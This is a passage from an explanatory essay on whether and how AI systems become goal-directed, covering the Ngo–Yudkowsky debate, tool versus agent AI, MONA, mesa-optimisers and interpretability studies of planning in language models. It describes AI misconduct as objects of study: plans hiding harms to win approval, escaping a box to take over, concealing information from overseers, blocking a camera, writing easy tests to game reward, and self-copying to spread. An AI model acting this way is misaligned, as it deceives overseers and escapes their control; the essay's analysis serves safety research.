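In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo restated his hope in terms of comparative advantage. He asked how agentic the *first* AI able to do some important task would be, since everyone agrees that a highly agentic and highly intelligent AI would be dangerous at almost any task. He argued that humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis because our intelligence, though general, leans towards building civilisations. An AI's intelligence might lean towards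 science instead. Another commenter objected that humans may have done these in that order because of their interests rather than the difficulty. Ngo also expected that systems would eventually be general enough to take over the world easily, even if they were better at other things, and that his argument would then stop helping.

### What the planner selects for

When Ngo first suggested a system that only writes plans down, Yudkowsky asked what criterion it uses to select the plans that humans look at. His question has at least three possible answers.

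The system could select plans that would *work*. The planner in the flood example was scored this way, so everything in the previous section about what working plans for hard aims tend to contain applies here too. The score neither rewards the system for influencing its readers nor penalizes plans that harm them.

It could select plans that people *approve*. Approval is also an outcome, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so this system is no longer the hypothetical planner that Ngo described, even though people judge its plans before anyone carries them out. In the flood example, the system again selects the embankment plan with the houses in the appendix, this time because the town council is more likely to sign it. When Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict the reply, Ngo said that feedback on plans might teach a system to make plans that receive good feedback instead of plans that are good.

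How bad this is depends on how well the system can predict its readers and how much they miss. If the council reads every appendix, hiding the houses gains nothing. Developers could also have the system look for plans with properties that anyone can check by reading the plan, such as a route that avoids motorways. Ngo described similar systems, whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties that aren't just about outcomes in the world. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky answers that such systems are possible but hard to build, because such constraints tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans effective.

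Finally, the system could select answers that are *accurate*. A forecaster that reports what it believes isn't trying to make anything happen, but selecting for accuracy can still favour some outcomes over others when the forecast affects what happens. Suppose the public asks a trusted system how likely a bank is to fail this week. If it announces 2%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 2%, but if it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are honest, but the 99% forecast gets a lower penalty under squared error, a common way to score forecasts. The squared error for a correct probability p averages p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.0099 at 99%, so a system that chose its announcements to minimise the penalty would announce 99% and start the bank run.

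Developers can avoid this by scoring the system only on events that its forecasts could not have influenced, such as records from before it existed, or by asking it what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI studying only data it had no part in causing would lack an important structural property of active science, and would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that happened to be a simple solution inside the network, and said he knew of no pivotal act that needed only the ability to study such data.

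### Looking for the plan

All of this concerns the plan once it exists. A reader of the published debate asked why people couldn't just request plans that would succeed if someone carried them out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that asking an AI for a nanobot plan, for example, could lead to two kinds of accident. The plan could be a booby trap that only looks like a nanobot plan, or the AI could break out of its box and take over the world while its operators thought it was still working on the plan.

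The second accident can happen even if nobody reads the output. Byrnes argued that if the plan requires new insights, the only way to produce it is to build something like an agent that is trying to produce it. This agent chooses among actions, such as rereading a journal article or thinking through a possibility. It sets itself subgoals, such as learning more about the chemistry of boron. It probably also needs some ability to monitor and improve its own thinking.

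He called these steps internal. Reading an article to understand boron better is an internal consequentialist action, while seizing more computing power to understand boron better is an external one. He wrote that we would have nothing to worry about if the AI took only internal actions, but that as far as he knew, nobody knows how to build a powerful agent that would definitely do so.

A system's internal steps can stay within the system, as they do in a chess program that can't act beyond the board. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar in mathematics. Human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought that an outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, might direct a search for proofs well enough without the system reflecting on itself.

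The boundary is much harder to keep when the planner can run code, search the internet or order experiments, and a planner for nanobots might need all three. Downloading an article and renting a server may then be the same kind of action, a command sent over a network. Both help with the boron problem, and a planner scored only on the plan's progress has no reason to prefer the article.

Producing an output can also be more dangerous than the output itself. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of a measurement accurate to the level of atoms. The capabilities needed to make it might be dangerous, but the output would be a harmless number on paper.

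### Tools and agents

This argument is older than the 2021 debate. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into driving that way.

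Karnofsky's two kinds of system, the agent and the tool, both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then performs that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would lead to and what the alternatives are. The tool is close to Ngo's hypothetical planner, with a helpful summary added.

The display is hard to build. A driver can take in a whole route at a glance and already knows what matters about it, but a plan to change the world's energy supply has millions of consequences, and the tool has to select which ones to mention. Selecting well requires a model of what users would want to know. If developers train that model by rewarding summaries that users like, they bring back the problem with approval.

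Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe. Agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a human to approve and carry out each step. He also argued that agents would be better at thinking, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. These are Byrnes's internal steps, and Branwen saw them as a reason people would want to build agents.

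His economic argument is a prediction about what people will build when nobody stops them, and it has held up well. It doesn't show that tools are useless or that agents are safe to use.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines an extreme case of a tool. The system is a GPT, a model trained to predict text, with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, and it is fairly cheap to run. It has no goals of its own and only produces text. Its builder has read the arguments about AI safety and believes that the system's deliberate limitations make it harmless.

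The builder asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. One way is to use a very capable system that keeps looking for paperclips, and there is one at hand, namely the model itself. So the model answers with a program that calls the model. A program of this kind repeats a few steps:

1. Ask the model which command would best help to get paperclips.
2. Run that command on a computer.
3. Add the result to the next question.
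4. Go back to the first step.

Each call to the model is still a single text prediction, but once someone runs the program, the whole system observes the world, acts on it and responds to what happens. Yudkowsky had said that a planner is one line of code away from an agent, and in this example the planner supplies the code. The danger is in the cognition, that is, in the search for the best answer, and agents are one way that search causes harm.

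The model in the example suggests the program only if something has selected for answers that would produce the most paperclips. A model that accurately predicts what people write would probably suggest an office supplier, because most people would. The example also requires the builder to run code whose effects he hasn't thought through, which people do every day.

A more critical commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that people kept expressing great confidence in a metaphorical picture of consequentialism without examining what lay beneath it. The commenter said one result was the claim that agency is orthogonal to optimisation power, which they called clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The example itself shows the flaw. If adding a loop gets more paperclips than a single answer would, then agency adds to the system's power,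 and the two aren't independent. Branwen had argued the same. The example still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that a system without goals can produce the parts of an agent.

Programmers soon began to build such loops on purpose. Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4 what to do next and then did it. Companies have since routinely connected language models to web browsers, code editors and email. Incidents involving these agents are relevant to judging an actual system. Their history matters for the hypothetical planner because it shows that people have repeatedly added the missing line of code, usually to make the system more useful.

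### Rewarding accuracy or foresight

Two proposals from 2025 try to keep the usefulness of a planner while changing what training selects for.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty, so the system gives probabilities and doesn't commit to one theory too early. Its answers are judged on accuracy. A well-posed question about probabilities has one right answer given the evidence and starting assumptions, so the system has less room to favour answers that serve some purpose.

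Scientist AI could still become part of an agent. A short program could run the four-step procedure for choosing by forecast and get its forecasts from Scientist AI. Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo therefore applies to Scientist AI, as it does to any good enough forecaster. The design addresses a different worry, that the forecaster might choose its answers to steer its users.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The threshold has to be very low for an agent that acts often. If each action has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has nearly a 10% chance of causing it at least once.

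The second proposal changes how developers train systems that do act. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Shah among them, describe it in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds the approval of an overseer, who judges how good the step looks for the future without waiting to see its results.

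Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded when the program passes. It can earn more reward by writing tests that are too easy. If thorough tests lead to an average final reward of 0.6 and easy tests to 1.0, ordinary training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the final reward doesn't affect how the AI learns to write tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and easy tests 0.2, training favours the thorough tests.

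One of the paper's three environments involved writing tests and code. In another, a language model reviewed loan applications and could pass along information it wasn't supposed to use by hiding it in its own intermediate text. In the third, an agent on a small grid pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted it to push in one box, but it could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in others. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the unwanted strategy in each environment, and MONA avoided it.

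These environments are small and deliberately simple, and their designers knew in advance which strategy to look for. The results support the fairly narrow claim that training doesn't teach a system to set up a later reward if that reward is never credited to the earlier step. A system trained this way may still think ahead, since it may need to predict the future to propose steps that the overseer will judge wise.

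MONA also leaves approval in place, so the system can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. It can't learn from reward a deception that takes several steps to succeed, unless the overseer approves of each step. The drawback is that the system will not learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, even if the strategy would have worked. MONA still requires forecasting where each step leads, but the overseer does it.

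## Consequentialism as a property of the cognition

MONA has the overseer, rather than the acting system, forecast where each step leads. This change is worthwhile only if it matters what goes on inside the acting system, which is roughly what Ngo argued against Yudkowsky. A structural account, which looks at how a system works inside, is one way to make his view precise. It counts a system as consequentialist if the system represents possible outcomes, scores them, and picks its actions by the score.

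Machine A qualifies because it simulates eight routes on its street map. Machine B copies a route from a table and Machine D always outputs the same turns, so neither qualifies, even on a morning when all three send the robot left-left-right.

### Optimisers and products of optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known definition of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. It is a product of optimisation, since its designer searched through possible tools for holding water in. The same is usually true of an ordinary image classifier, because training searched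 for its parameters and the finished network needn't search for anything.

A trained network could still be an optimiser, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. Gradient descent is itself a search, so there would then be two optimisers, possibly with different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below".

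Suppose developers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things will do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second agent will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. Developers couldn't predict this from its training record, but they could from its internal objective if they were able to read it.

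It is hard to infer a system's objective from its behaviour alone, because any object's behaviour perfectly serves some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly serves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches to have a more meaningful objective than this, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. They also admit that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is an optimiser.

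### Steering a single run

A heat-seeking missile is hard to classify because it repeatedly corrects its course until it hits a small target, but may never compare two courses. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work on mesa-optimisers, argued that people use "optimisation" for two different things.

In *selection*, a process tries candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best. An algorithm that tests many settings for a neural network does this. It can try any setting at any time, a bad one does no lasting harm, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a process steers a single run. A guided missile, for example, flies one path, and each correction affects which corrections are possible later.

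A selection process and a controller can both hit a target that is small compared with the alternatives. For a selection process, we can list the candidates and compare the winner with a random one. But a controller's alternatives are paths it never took, so we have to decide which counterfactuals to count.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control, which Demski thought excluded too much. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down inside it. A missile may keep a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula. A chess program is also a controller, since it has to play each game well and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents somewhere in this sequence before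 the chess program. He also warned that a controller with no internal search could push powerfully towards something its makers never intended, though not by planning a betrayal.

One of Hubinger's co-authors defended the narrower definition in the comments on *Selection vs Control*, arguing that a selector given a very different input still looks for whatever scores well, while a controller may stop working. The co-author had low confidence in this argument and said that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be better, since behaviour does the damage, but the group had been unable to find one.

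Another commenter objected to treating control as the cruder method. Heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require comparing heating schedules, because leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough works best. Search is useful when it isn't obvious which action brings the goal closer. So if a system doesn't search, the problem may have been easy, or someone may have already solved it.

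Search can also fail completely, because it compares options only within the system's model of the world. Machine A may be using last week's map, which could be out of date. Even if its parcel never arrives, Machine A is a consequentialist on the structural account because of how it chose the route.

### The cat and the mouse

Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to apply the idea to a cat. Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that the visual cortex probably does little searching, but pointed out that a cat also has to find movements that end with the mouse caught. Ngo then suggested that the consequentialism might happen in the moment between the cat recognising the mouse and its motor cortex producing the signals for catching it.

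Yudkowsky answered that the whole cat lies between the eyes seeing the mouse and the limbs moving. He called the cat a "baby consequentialist" because it gets similar results when its surroundings vary. He accepted that the visual cortex is less consequentialist than the rest, but he considered this way of reasoning dangerous in general, because someone who kept dividing the cat up could inspect every neuron and find no consequentialism in any of them.

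Yudkowsky explained that cats, as far as he knew, don't imagine plans that cut across domains. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes may occur throughout its brain. On the next hunt the brain looks up the changed patterns, and no single lookup has to involve a search. The lookups all push towards catching the mouse because past hunts adjusted them in that direction. As he concedes in Ngo and Yudkowsky, this makes the cat's consequentialist parts harder to point to. By the same reasoning, if a missed mouse leaves the visual cortex unchanged, the visual cortex isn't part of the loop. Yudkowsky said that all this applies to humans too, but that they also do more explicit searching, which is part of why humans, unlike cats, have spaceships.

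Ngo asked whether control also counts as search, citing Demski's distinction and the example of a footballer dribbling a ball. The conversation moved on to time machines before he got a direct answer.

Yudkowsky's explanation of the cat is plausible, but if stored patterns count as consequentialist because of what shaped them, then the consequentialism is in the shaping, and the brain only carries out the result when the cat pounces. An exact copy of the cat, assembled by chance this morning, would hunt just as well tonight, even though it had never learned from missing a mouse. If the copy is a consequentialist, the history wasn't essential. If it isn't, then two identical brains running the same computation differ in whether they are consequentialist, so the property doesn't belong to the computation.

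In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod accepts the view that we should look for consequentialism in the process that shaped a system rather than in the system itself. This works well for a bottle cap but less well for a chess program, which compares moves during the game, whatever its designers did beforehand.

A living cat also differs from a network whose developers have stopped training it. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, another LessWrong essay, points out that such a network still chooses actions after deployment, but feedback no longer changes how it chooses. A cat keeps learning while it acts, so we can treat the cat and its learning as one system that is still correcting itself. We can't treat a network with fixed parameters this way unless we count its training run, which has already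 ended.

### A blink and a very large table

A blink protects the eye from an approaching fly. The structural account excludes this reflex because nothing in it compares a closed eye with an injured one. An account based on history has to include it, since natural selection favoured animals that blinked in time. Some other criterion must then distinguish the blink from a cat's pounce on a mouse. The obvious difference is that the cat will go round a chair to reach the mouse, while a blink is much the same whatever is coming.

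The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers store in a machine every sensible typed conversation that could fit into a fixed time, such as an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

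Machine B would become a machine of this sort if its table were complete. In a city with 100 streets, each open or closed, the table needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. If Machine A were used to fill in every row, Machine B would deliver the parcel whenever Machine A does. Someone trying to stop the robot by closing streets would do equally badly against either machine. Yet Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately is never a mesa-optimiser.

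This result is not a problem for the structural account if such tables never get built. When Ngo suggested that minds might follow rules as naturally as they pursue goals, Yudkowsky made a related point by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A book that worked would need a vast number of rules, much as Soares's complete plan for a series of experiments needed a branch for every possible result. A search procedure can be much shorter. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than the list of turns for one long maze.

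These cases pull apart three things that people may have in mind when they call a system consequentialist:

| System | Scores outcomes and picks by the score | Past results or a designer shaped it | Reaches the same end when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | No | Yes | No |
| Cat hunting a mouse | Perhaps in part | Yes | Yes |
| Complete route table from a planner | No | Yes | Yes |
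| Identical table typed by chance | No | No | Yes |
| Machine A with a current map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine A with an outdated map | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Only the first column describes the present computation. The structural account's emphasis on that column is right if the question is how the system works. The account is less helpful to someone standing in front of the robot, who mostly cares about the last column.

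### What reward leaves behind

Are trained networks more like Machine A or more like the cat? Reinforcement learning makes the question vivid, because people often describe it as training a system to maximise reward. In one simple method, REINFORCE, a program changes a network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and the term with ∇ is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes a more likely. R is the reward, and α sets the step size. When the reward is large, the program therefore strengthens whatever led to the action. The network doesn't need to represent R, just as a rat can learn a maze without a concept of calories.

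In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward chisels patterns of thought into a network, and that those patterns need not include a desire for reward. His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it reliably chooses getting reward without eating a pizza over eating the pizza without getting reward. Turner didn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that value reward for its own sake.

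In a note from September 2023, he limited the essay to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a network directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. In the best reply, Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Their exchange prompted the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*. AlphaZero, for example, is rewarded in training for winning, and it searches ahead for moves that lead to a win.

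Other critics cite reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, as evidence that today's language models optimise reward too. But a model might repeat a trick out of habit if the trick earned reward in training. Turner's test would need a new situation in which the model can get reward only by a trick that training never strengthened.

Even if Turner is right about reward, a network could still plan, for example by searching for ways to get pizza. His argument is about which outcomes a trained system pursues, not whether it compares outcomes at all.

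### When searching is worth it

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect that some training will produce search. Measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, and the system will meet N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on habits, which it has to divide among the N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

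(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. More search is worth building until one further bit of it costs N bits of training. The more varied the situations, the more search it pays to build.

For illustration, let P be 10,000 and suppose that x bits of search cost x² bits to build:

| Different situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation from habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
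| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search hardly helps when there are only two situations, but with a thousand it is worth devoting all the available resources to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. An important one here is that situations don't overlap. Real situations do, so a habit that works in one often works in others, which is how a cat can catch many different mice.

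A preference for short programs favours search, while a penalty on running time favours habits learned in training. Gradient descent may also miss a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place, because it improves a network by small steps. In 2019, developers used far more computing power to train most models than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured habits. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation back to when the model is used.

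Yudkowsky's own reason, which he gave to Ngo, was that a hard problem contains many smaller problems, and training may find one set of overlapping patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. He didn't claim that this happens whenever a system performs well. He suspected that GPT-3 relied on an enormous number of shallow memorised patterns, and he and Ngo agreed that one can test this kind of suspicion by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails.

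### A goal for each conversation

A trained system could also pursue goals without having a lasting goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* (Violet Hour, 2024) distinguishes three properties that discussions of AI goals tend to treat as one.

The first is *internal coherence*. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever when a note sounds. If we move it six steps from the lever, we expect it to walk six steps, because the parts of the rat work together to get food. An ant infected with a certain parasite is less coherent. It forages by day, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and the parasite can continue its life cycle.

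*Behavioural flexibility* is the ability to get round obstacles. A cactus is coherent, since its spines protect it from being eaten, but it isn't flexible, because it grows them even in a greenhouse, where nothing would eat it. A system whose goals kept changing could be good at overcoming obstacles but have no steady direction.

*Consequentialist planning* requires much more. The system must prefer certain outcomes in every context, those preferences must extend beyond the current training episode, and it must choose its outputs because it judges that they best satisfy the preferences.

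Violet Hour expects developers to produce coherent and flexible AI systems, because such systems are useful, but sees little reason to expect consequentialist planning by default. An assistant might work today to get its user to a meeting next Thursday, and work on a scientific question in another conversation. Although it pursues some outcome in every conversation, it need not pursue the same outcome in all of them.

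Violet Hour also constructs a reply from Yudkowsky's remarks. If a system is reliably helpful across conversations, some mechanism must be selecting helpful outputs by a fairly stable criterion. To do useful work, the system must also take account of later effects. A system that searches coherently for high scores will then look as if it has one utility function. Violet Hour grants the mechanism and the stable criterion, but answers that the criterion might be "do what the user asked, helpfully and honestly", which isn't a state of the world that the system tries to bring about everywhere. Some utility function will always fit what a system does, but the system may not run on one, as in the bottle cap example.

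The distinction matters for two well-known stories of AI takeover. In one, an AI behaves well in training only because this serves a long-term goal of its own. In the other, an AI comes to value reward so much that it seizes control of its supply. Violet Hour argues that both require consequentialist planning.

A commenter replied that a takeover could begin with an assistant that never has a lasting goal. In the commenter's example, one copy of the assistant receives a page of innocuous text containing a typo that makes it pursue paperclips. It breaks into some computers, starts more copies, gives them all the same page, and finally writes a new program that maximises paperclips permanently. The commenter conceded that the first of the two stories, as Violet Hour tells it, does need preferences that outlast the episode.

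Both seem right. A system needs lasting goals to wait through training, but some ways of doing harm don't require them. The structural account requires only that a system represent outcomes, score them and pick by the score, so an assistant that does this for one conversation is a consequentialist during that conversation.

### The blender

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Yudkowsky to apply the idea to particular AI systems. He imagined developers training an AI in Minecraft and rewarding it for feats such as finding diamonds or slaying dragons. He asked whether the AI would become a "laser-like consequentialist" that goes straight for the next feat, or acquire a mixture of drives for food, tools and so on, as humans did.

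Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on how the developers built it. If they copied AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, they would write a tree search by hand and train networks to suggest and evaluate moves for it. Any tendency that got in the way of the feats would probably show up in training, where gradient descent could remove it, provided the system later faced the same conditions. He judged systems like AlphaGo more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, far less so.

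Alexander found the second judgement puzzling, since GPT-2 very consistently pursues the goal of imitating text. Yudkowsky answered that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that goal. He would think differently about a blender that, in several different houses, spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, got some apples and blended them. It would be unlikely to reach the same outcome from such different starting points unless something was steering it there.

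That is a test of behaviour, whereas he judged AlphaGo mainly by its tree search. The two are consistent if the blender's behaviour is evidence of what is inside it. But the complete route table would pass the blender test without any search, so passing is good evidence only if we can rule out something like the table.

Alexander also asked what AlphaGo was missing, given that it does search. He and Yudkowsky discussed more frightening versions. One spontaneously plays badly against people so that they play more games and it can win more in total. Another copies itself onto poorly defended servers to play more Go. AlphaGo does neither because the only outcomes it compares are positions on the board. A far more powerful computer searching by brute force would be a purer consequentialist about Go, but it wouldn't copy itself onto servers either. To judge a system by its structure, we have to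 know which outcomes it represents as well as whether it searches.

For GPT-2, Yudkowsky again looked at the system's history, and said that the training process that created it was "sort of consequentialist". His verdict doesn't necessarily apply to later language models, which developers have also trained with reinforcement learning to complete long tasks. Even for GPT-2 it was an educated guess, because nobody knew what was going on inside the network.

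## What has been found inside trained networks

Yudkowsky could only guess about GPT-2, but researchers now have ways to check guesses like his. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can read or change these numbers.

Researchers read a network's activations by recording them on many inputs and training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from them, such as a chess move two turns away. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain that information. Researchers often change activations through *activation patching*. They run the network on two similar inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They can also *steer* the network by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations.

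Neither method detects planning by itself. Machine B, which copies its route from a table, first records whether the bridge is open. A probe could use that record to predict that the robot will end up on the ferry, although B never considers the ferry. Patching in the record from another morning could also change B's route, because B would copy a different row. Better evidence would come from finding a stored destination, changing only that, and seeing the robot's turns lead to the new one. Machine A would pass this test, but Machine B couldn't because it has no stored destination.

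### Writing towards a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could start the second line without having chosen a rhyme and look for one near the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the second strategy in 14 open models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next token, even though the rhyme was about eight tokens away.

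They then tested whether the models used this information. In one of their five pairs of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. The table shows some of the results from replacing the activations in every layer. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

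| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on what it has stored at the line break. The other models get the rhyme from the earlier word they have to rhyme with, and changing what is stored at the line break has almost no effect, even in models where a probe can detect the rhyme there. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which are parts of the network that copy information between positions. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but that can't explain the difference between 67% and 2%.

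Research on rhyme planning grew quickly after Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its best-known example, as described in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model was given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. Anthropic's researchers found activations at the line break that seemed to stand for "rabbit". When they suppressed these, the model wrote that his hunger was a powerful habit. The words before the rhyme changed too, as Machine A's turns would if someone changed its destination. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

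Their own study covers 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations for first lines ending in each sound, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering sometimes also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote about soaring above where true joy will sing. When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote about soaring above, bathed in a golden light.

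To check whether a second line sets up its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that all the models they tested plan in this way.

That conclusion is probably too strong. In most models the steering worked only at the last word of the first line, where it may simply change the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it has to produce one would respond the same way. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits what Ma and Rui found.

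Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, under which a model plans if it represents a future word and that representation causes it to write both the word and a context that prepares for it. It isn't enough for a model to represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen split the activations into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article.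 Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" more likely.

To test whether the numbers for "accountant" just happen to make "an" more likely directly, the researchers boosted the planning features again while freezing all the other features. The effect became much weaker, so the planning features work partly through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

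The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets, typically retrieving the first line's rhyme sound as the second line neared its end. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed that sound and injected another. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound up to about 40% of the time, while the best of them normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new ending made it no more likely than the original words did.

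Some of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues may be about how far ahead the models plan. Hanna and Ameisen did find features in the larger models that seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night". A model that prepared only the last few words of each line could pass the missing-word test without planning the whole line.

These results fit part of the structural account on a small scale. A model sometimes picks a word because of a later word that it represents. However, the later word is only a few tokens away in the model's own text, and none of these experiments shows a model scoring several endings and keeping the best.

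Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might be weak. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction, and they expect it to put more pressure on models to plan.

### Future moves in chess and Sokoban

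Look-ahead is easier to test in games, because researchers can work out the best future moves and search for them in the network's activations. The best-known result is in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studies the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. The network takes in a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move.

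"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the Leela Chess Zero network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched the resulting activations into the network's run on the original board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The square the researchers had changed and the square where the first move lands also mattered, for obvious reasons. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced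 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

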